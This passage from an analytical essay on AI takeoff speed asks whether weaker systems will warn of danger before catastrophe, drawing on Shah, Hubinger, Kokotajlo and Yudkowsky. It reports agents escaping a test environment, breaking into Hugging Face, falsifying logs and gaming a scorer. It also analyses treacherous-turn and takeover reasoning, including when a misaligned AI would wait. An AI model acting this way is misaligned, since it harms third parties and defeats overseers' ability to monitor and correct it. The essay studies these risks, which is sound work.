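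Small differences in r greatly change how long a takeoff lasts. With the same four-month start, the whole series takes about 65 months if r is 1.1, 37 months if it is 1.2 and 14 months if it is 2, though all three count mathematically as explosions. Christiano's series, in which each interval is half the last, is the most explosive case the formula allows. It holds only if each doubling takes no more research than the one before, even after the easy ideas have been used up.

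### Where the simple model breaks down

New systems take time to train. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If no doubling could take less than three months, the thousandfold improvement with r = 1.5 would take 31 months instead of 17.5. With a one-month minimum, it would take 18.5 months, because most of the ten doublings take longer than a month anyway. Training time therefore rules out infinitely many doublings in a finite time, but it doesn't lengthen a takeoff much unless the minimum is fairly high. Developers can also improve a model by training it further, without starting a full run.

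The formula also assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that AI does nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster than people did, and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. If the two parts have to happen in sequence, research goes only about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would raise this to just ten times.

Judgement is a plausible candidate for the remaining tenth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful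 outputs. This works best when a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

Finally, software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. If it were a thousandfold improvement away, the takeoff with r = 1.5 would reach it after about 17 months. The limit would cap the AI's capability, but it wouldn't give people more time to respond.

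### The shortage of computing power

Sceptics' best argument against an explosion is that experiments take time and resources. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026), the software developer Andrew O'Shei accepts that AI lets researchers write code and fix faults in hours instead of days, but he argues that they still need time on a computing cluster, electricity and clean data to test their ideas. On his account, speeding up the researchers mostly makes the queue for the hardware longer. Linch is far more worried about the feedback loop, but argues similarly in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that the atomic bomb would not have been ready in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

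A small change to the model shows how serious the objection is. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If A doubles, the AI labour doubles but the number of chips stays the same, so effort rises only by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the last, becomes

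2^(1/r) ÷ √2

For r = 1.5, each doubling now takes about 12% longer than the one before, so progress slows down, although the same value of r previously led to an explosion. Progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 2.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. The supply of experiments then doubles along with the labour, and the original formula applies again. But this works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Some methods do well on a small model and fail on a large one, and testing those still takes a large share of the cluster.

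AI may also choose better experiments and learn more from each one, which would shorten the queue for the hardware. This improvement has a limit, though, because researchers would still have to run some experiments even if AI chose them perfectly.

So the dispute is largely about how much research effort rises when software efficiency doubles. It rises by a factor of 1.41 if hardware constrains research as much as in the example, and by 2 if better software removes the constraint. With r = 1.5, progress accelerates if the factor is above about 1.59. A takeoff could therefore be fast even if the sceptics are right that hardware constrains research, because the constraint may be too weak to prevent it.

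### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The published part of the assessment relies mainly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

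METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, which matches 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Lifland and several of his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger:

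1. Progress comes from growth in computing power as well as from better software. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If computing power contributes only a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Since AI may not be behind all of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
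2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary figure at around 10.

By this estimate, Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work each day. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In a note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates productivity from the amount of code the company produces. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that researchers were therefore more than twice as productive, provided each line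 of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

The third step of Cotra's estimate matters most for the length of a takeoff. If ideas get harder to find and AI still keeps research at double its old pace for months, then AI's contribution must be growing. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether this growth is the start of an explosion or a single large gain spreading through a company. In the second case, the speed-up would level off once AI had taken over all the work it can do.

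Outsiders also have to take much on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), reports that METR concluded it had seen nothing that would prevent further acceleration, neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns. This is the most important finding for the dispute about computing power, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

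In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast research is moving, since AI could lead a quarter of the projects without being faster than the people it replaced, or make everyone ten times as fast without leading any.

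Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, people who planned for a long timeline should revise their assumptions. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches half in about February 2027. A standard S-shaped curve through the same two points, taking the February figure as 1%, reaches half in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and estimated that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The first three dates span about eight months, which is a long time if the takeoff might last only 18 months.

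### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on a largely software-based set of tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate from 27 hours, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year in a little under two years.

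METR's estimate of the doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

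Each doubling of AI's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth as models passed through the shorter range may be due to the way the scale measures progress rather than to faster progress.

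The trend may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration in three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, and computers can check the answers. Programming is a large part of AI research, so even a narrow acceleration can drive the feedback loop. But the loop could stall at the judgement tasks on which models did badly in METR's other tests.

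### Pretraining loss

A different measurement appeared to show a much larger jump. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that developers could use the measure to set shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

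The sharp drop in loss could reflect a backlog of ordinary human research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied two years of such research in one model. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although they came out nearly three years apart. He also lists technical worries, including the small test sample and a change in how the models divide text into units. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

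Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the same limitation when releasing Anthropic's loss curve. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break in trend matching OpenAI's. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

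The sevenfold figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a takeoff will last. But it shows that pretraining can improve quickly again after years of apparent stagnation, which weakens the case for expecting an early limit on software progress. Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as soon as 2027, partly because of contributions from AI.

### Estimates of the whole takeoff

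Forethought's most explicit estimate is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. In the simple formula, with a first doubling of four months, the top of that range gives a takeoff of about 10 months and the middle gives about three years. At the bottom, progress slows down. Their full model also allows for limits on software and for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

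The AI Futures Project estimates a year to a year and a half. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months. They later raised the figure to 75%. At that pace, a takeoff that lasts one year in the scenario would last 16 months. People also cite a figure of about 18 months from the project's 2026 model, but it covers a somewhat different period, from automated coding to AI better than top human experts.

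METR's assessment then pushed the group's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define such a researcher roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. They also calculated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Cotra goes further in the subtitle of her post, noting that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

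Forecasts like these depend heavily on the shape of the curve the forecasters choose. One version of the original *AI 2027* forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months. The assumed 10% almost entirely determines the result, because the doubling times add up to 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1) whatever the starting horizon. A model that could manage only a one-second task would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could already work for a week.

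A physicist made a related objection in a discussion with the AI Futures Project, arguing that AI does not need an infinite time horizon to be superhuman. It only needs to handle tasks too long for a person to finish in a career, perhaps ten years of continuous work, and an ordinary exponential trend will get there eventually. The project replied by pointing to a simple model in which people and AI both achieve more the longer they work. At present AI starts ahead, but people gain more from each extra hour and overtake it. Once AI also gains more per hour than people do, they never overtake it, and its time horizon becomes infinite even though its ability is still finite. The reply explains why the measured trend might bend upwards, but not when it would.

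The group itself has come to distrust this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The new method follows more directly from the feedback loop, but it needs good measurements of that speed-up, and estimates for Anthropic range from a little over 2 times to about 12 times.

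Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting has no record of resolved predictions to calibrate against, and that nobody has independently validated its most influential models. The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the forecasters talk to one another and several reacted to the same METR assessment. A takeoff of one to three years after AI automates most AI research is still the most reasonable central estimate. It corresponds to a value near the middle of Forethought's range for r and allows for some delay from hardware and slow experiments. A few months is possible if r is high and experiments come to need much less computing power. More than a decade is also possible, but only if limited computing power or reliance on human judgement slows progress much more than either has so far at Anthropic.

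The next year or two should help show how long a takeoff might last. If the pace of research levels off at about double its old rate while AI takes over more and more of the work, a shortage of computing power or some other bottleneck is probably limiting further acceleration. If the pace keeps rising without faster growth in computing power, each doubling is taking less time than the last. Most of the progress is then still to come, and it may take less time than the takeoff has taken so far.

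## Whether weaker systems show the danger first

A takeoff of one to three years would still produce many systems weaker than the last one. The optimistic argument requires some of them to go wrong in ways that people notice and survive. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained why he expected this in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts about his relative optimism.

### Shah's argument

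Shah thought gradual progress would help because people could correct an AI system while it was in use, and because systems would probably fail in survivable ways before any failed fatally. He presumed developers would learn from the early failures.

Shah's reasoning was mostly about deception. He could barely imagine AI causing human extinction without deceiving people, because people would switch off a system that ignored the possibility of human interference. A system that caused extinction would therefore have to be good at deception. Shah said he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed an earlier system deceiving people about something less important. If a system withheld information that it clearly had, people would investigate why.

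He allowed for one exception. People might hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems that ran it better than they could, until people had little say in it. No system would have deceived anyone, so people would have no deception to discover.

Shah guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction, even without extra work by people worried about humanity's long-term future. His estimate considered only the risk from AI systems that work against people in pursuit of aims people don't share, and he gave it before adjusting for what other researchers believed. He told his interviewers that 90% felt far too confident. He later wrote that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

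The estimate depended heavily on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted this figure even less. If both figures are taken literally, he could have given such a jump a probability of at most 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%, because his total risk was 10%. That limit assumes gradual progress carried no risk. Someone who agreed with him about the danger of a jump but gave it a 50% chance of happening would have to put the total risk at 35% or more.

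Shah held much the same view in December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he was speaking for himself and not for his employer, Google DeepMind. He considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and he still expected people to see problems coming. He saw some risk that AI systems that had behaved well would stop doing so when they first became able to take over. But he thought researchers could already practise on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisors. He saw a bigger challenge in getting known safety work done among the competing demands of an AI company. The interview came out in June 2026, a month before the incident that has tested his argument most seriously so far.

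### Fixing causes or patching symptoms

Shah told AI Impacts that he thought developers who saw a failure would find out what had caused it. He expected others to disagree and predict a quick patch, and he guessed that they had in mind the field's habit of applying more computing power to a problem until something seems to work.

Shah's own example was fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that researchers take up problems they can see. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would withdraw a profitable system, because hardly any company had to. When Bergal suggested that competition might push developers to carry on despite safety failures, Shah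 answered that extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. That gives a company a reason to stop only if it believes the failure it sees is related to the risk of extinction.

Patching is especially risky when the fault is deception. Suppose a system deceives its users in 100 kinds of situation, and its developers can detect the deception in 90 of them. They penalise every case they detect until they find no more. The system may then be honest in all 100 kinds of situation, or only in those 90. The developers detect no deception either way, but in the second case it continues in the 10 kinds of situation where they can't detect it.

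### Systems that wait

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it is certain it can hide everything is a version of the more basic problem that Bostrom called the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose aims conflict with its makers' aims behaves well only while they could still shut it down or retrain it. A more capable system would also be better at seeming trustworthy, so people might grow more confident as the danger increased.

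The essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* examines the problem using an imagined AI called Alex, which understands that it is a machine-learning model, how its designers train it, and how they think. While people control its rewards, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe and sometimes secretly manipulating them, because they sometimes misjudge its behaviour and reward it for deceiving them.

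A small calculation gives the conditions under which waiting makes sense. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, and w its chance of eventually succeeding if it waits. It does better to act now only if

p > w

If the system expects waiting to give it a 90% chance of success, it will hold back whether its chance of succeeding now is 10% or 80%, and people will see nothing wrong. But if its developers are about to replace it, waiting might give it only a 5% chance, and an attempt with a 10% chance becomes worthwhile. Nine out of ten such attempts would fail, and each failure would be a warning.

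So a system waits only if it cares about something beyond its current task, expects to be around later, and can judge its own chances. A system that overestimates its chances will also give itself away. The treacherous turn is a serious possibility for systems that meet all these conditions, but many weaker systems may not meet them all.

### Systems that share a flaw

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who now works at Anthropic, gave another reason to doubt that warnings would come. He expected the advanced AI systems in use at any one time to be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new model for every job. Most other organisations will buy access to it, and the few that compete will probably copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also use each generation to help build the next. Hubinger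 concluded that the systems would be either all aligned or all misaligned, and to about the same degree.

If AI systems were all misaligned and good at hiding it, they could wait and then act together, even in a gradual takeoff. This makes the alignment of the first advanced system very important, since later systems will probably inherit its faults.

Similarity between systems can greatly reduce the chance of a warning. Suppose that 20 separately designed systems each have an independent 10% chance of revealing a dangerous flaw while people can still survive it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 are copies that behave identically, the chance is only 10%.

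But copies behave identically only in identical circumstances. A company may give its model millions of different tasks, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks will appear about ten times in a million. Once developers find the fault in one copy, they know to look for it in the rest. A shared fault is therefore likely to stay hidden only if the systems conceal it or nothing has triggered it yet.

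Shah replied to Hubinger that systems built in the same way could still differ in alignment, because developers train them further for different jobs. Hubinger thought this extra training would mostly point a general system at a task without changing its aims. Shah also listed several ways in which people might still get a warning:

- A clumsy system does something that makes it obvious how a more capable version would behave.
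- A misaligned system tries to deceive people, and they catch it.
- A system that is about to be replaced takes a long shot.
- A person demonstrates the misalignment convincingly.
- Another AI system exposes it.

Shah thought similarity made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought it also made people less likely to catch a deceptive system, because a coordinated plan is harder to foil, and made a system less likely to try a long shot, because a system loses little by being replaced if its replacement shares its aims. In the calculation above, replacement would then no longer lower w.

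Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because they meant different things by a warning. Hubinger meant obvious harm from a system in use, and he agreed that similarity between AI systems would not stop researchers from finding deception in a laboratory. Shah also counted laboratory findings, because he cared mostly about whether the evidence would convince experts. Hubinger replied that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

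### Whether missing warnings imply a jump

Kokotajlo joined the same discussion and challenged Shah on a narrower point. Shah had argued that people deceive one another and everyone knows it happens, so we should expect the same from AI by default. The only good reason he had heard for such warnings to be missing was a sudden jump in ability, and he thought this would probably be the explanation if they never came.

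Kokotajlo gave the example of a ship's captain who suspects that the crew may mutiny. The mutineers keep quiet until enough sailors have turned against the captain for the mutiny to succeed, so discontent can spread steadily without giving the captain a failed mutiny to learn from. Kokotajlo distinguished an AI's ability to take over the world from its abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three could improve smoothly, but if the abilities to deceive and to judge came first, no system would try to take over until it was likely to win.

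Shah agreed that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think this mattered much. He had smaller warnings in mind, such as an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the company would try to get the money back and would shut the system down, so a capable AI would have reason not to take it. He accepted that there could be exceptions, such as an AI that had a short-term goal and didn't mind being shut down afterwards.

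At Kokotajlo's request, Shah estimated the chances of four levels of warning. He assumed that progress was continuous and that the problem was still unsolved when AI systems capable of deliberately causing each level of harm were doing a significant share of the world's work. He gave a 95% chance of a warning with minor damage, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug despite knowing the owner would object. He gave 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, 60% for major destruction that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

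Kokotajlo's mutiny example shows that warnings can be absent even without a sudden jump in capabilities. Whether they will be absent depends on which abilities AI systems develop first. If systems can deceive people before they can tell when they will get away with it, some will get caught.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were caught, though not immediately. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether an AI can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

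| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon began leaving messages too. | |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but let it run. |
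| 4–7 July | Heavy activity knocked out an internal service. | Staff found a serious breach, took the service offline and repaired it. They restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board, left the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. |
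| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. | After a new alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. |
| 26 August | | OpenAI published its technical report. |

OpenAI employees saw part of the behaviour 46 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and received an alert about it 14 days before the agents got in.

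METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In July OpenAI had thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting them. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

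### Agents that did not wait

Much of this fits Shah's prediction. Models well short of superintelligence misbehaved seriously, the damage was limited, and investigators could reconstruct many of the models' motives from their written reasoning. The incident was at least as serious as the crimes that Shah had given a 90% chance. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

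The agents were also much less patient than the AI in Bostrom's account. One of them noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has little to gain by waiting, so its w is close to zero and even a poor chance of success may be worth taking. Such recklessness makes early warnings likely, but it may become less common as developers give agents longer projects and aims that last beyond a single task.

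Some of the agents' behaviour already suggested this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments the group could learn from. Several of the agents that volunteered ended their runs early. An agent that will sacrifice its own score for a group that outlasts it could also have a reason to wait if waiting helped the group.

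Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. These attempts were small tests, fairly easy to spot, and meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But a human reviewer might rely on the same records, and the investigators discovered the falsification only on their second-to-last day.

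Six months earlier, in a typical publicly documented case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra thought that after another jump as large as the one from those cases to the Hugging Face attack, agents could be motivated to try to keep a hidden foothold inside the company that made them. She expected them to be capable of it within about six months, and she was not sure people would get another warning as clear as this attack before it was too late. If she is right, progress could be gradual by most economic measures and still leave very few serious warnings between harmless cheating and a loss of control.

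The evidence on Hubinger's argument is mixed. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed their models hacking real systems during pre-release tests. Related models, and even models from different companies, may therefore share dangerous tendencies. But the agents did not wait and act in unison. They got in one another's way, some ignored requests to pause, and about 500 of those on the message board stayed out of the attack. The shared tendency probably made the problem easier to notice, because so many agents misbehaved.

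### How OpenAI responded to the early failures

OpenAI's conduct is also a test of whether developers fix causes or only symptoms. In early July its staff treated the problem as a security breach. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they blocked the route by which agents had gained extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. This happened to wipe the message board, although those leading the response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Agents had built another by the day after the evaluations restarted. The staff had fixed a real software fault, but the models still had the same tendencies.

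After the attack, OpenAI investigated much more deeply. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The models rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they went on. Training had probably made this worse. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI stopped work on that model and announced that it would change its training methods and strengthen isolation and monitoring.

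The company also reported that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, but the reduction depends on those instructions and software, so the tendency could return if someone ran the same model without them.

As Shah predicted, OpenAI eventually looked for causes, but only after its agents had broken into another company. It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in May and June. If developers usually patch early failures quickly and investigate properly only after public harm, many of the smaller warnings Shah expected will do less good than he hoped.

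### Failures that nobody notices

The Hugging Face agents were fairly easy to catch because they disabled a service, set off alarms and attacked a company with its own security team. Quieter failures are harder to find. When OpenAI searched its training records after the attack, it found that one agent assigned to recreate a piece of software had instead copied the original through a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, and had earned a high reward. It also found rare cases of agents passing messages to one another through unauthorised channels during training.

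OpenAI ran this search with monitors it had improved after learning what the agents did in July. These monitors should be better at finding the same behaviour again, but they may still miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

The outside investigators couldn't be sure they had found everything either. They saw no agent succeed in altering its old logs, but Cotra notes that they couldn't rule out that some did after 13 July, when the period they studied ended.

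The chance of detection matters even to people who think that misalignment is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and tests then find nothing wrong. If the tests would catch 95% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

But if they would catch only 30%, it falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

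In the second case, the clean result barely changes the estimate of how dangerous the system is. Nobody knows the detection rate for a system that is trying to hide. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training models to misbehave and checking how many the tests catch, but a model that learned to hide on its own might be better at hiding.

### Failures inside the company

Even when employees notice a failure, other people may not hear about it. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no customer could have reported its behaviour. Until Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, only OpenAI's employees could have raised the alarm, and they knew different parts of what had happened. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the breach in July didn't know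 how important the messages were.

The public found out because the agents attacked a company that detected the break-in and announced it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and publish it. OpenAI did eventually publish an unflattering account, including the alert its staff had received in June. But it asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the early warnings. Redwood also notes that the investigation did not extend to checking OpenAI's own report, and that OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

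METR still called the arrangement an excellent precedent, because OpenAI had provided about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Outsiders usually see far less, but OpenAI shared the transcripts voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules for reporting serious incidents may not cover the internal model.

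Secrecy matters more as AI development speeds up. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR recently measured, the internal model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best public one can. In an 18-month takeoff, the same delay would leave the public behind by a third of the takeoff. The weaker systems in Shah's argument might fail in many instructive ways, but few people outside the company would know unless someone inside told them.

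## The argument that there is only one attempt

Developers could notice and learn from every failure of their weaker systems and still have to trust a stronger system whose failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this step.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay that MIRI published in June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". In his view, developers can run any number of earlier trials and learn from systems too weak to kill anyone, but once they run a system that could kill everyone, they can't learn from a bad enough mistake. His examples of such a system include one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.

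Yudkowsky would accept imperfect alignment, as long as a powerful AI had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argues that scientists normally write such textbooks by trying ideas that fail, and that in this case a failure at the wrong moment would leave nobody to try the next idea.

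Yudkowsky and Soares made the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. The book's online supplement has an analogy, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), by Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town. If he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job.

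The argument has three premises:

- Systems able to cause irreversible harm differ from weaker ones in ways that matter to alignment.
- Nobody can safely test beforehand whether an alignment method will survive the difference.
- People can't undo a failure at that point.

Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

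If the premises are true, people have to succeed at something they have never been able to test under real conditions. They may still succeed, depending on how much the real conditions differ from the tests and how well they understand what they are building.

### How different strong systems would be

The most important difference, as in the story about Bob, is that an AI that can't take over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky also expects that a sharp gain in ability would cause many problems at about the same time. His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, and for tens of thousands of years their desires mostly had that result. Then they invented contraception and much other technology too quickly for evolution to respond.

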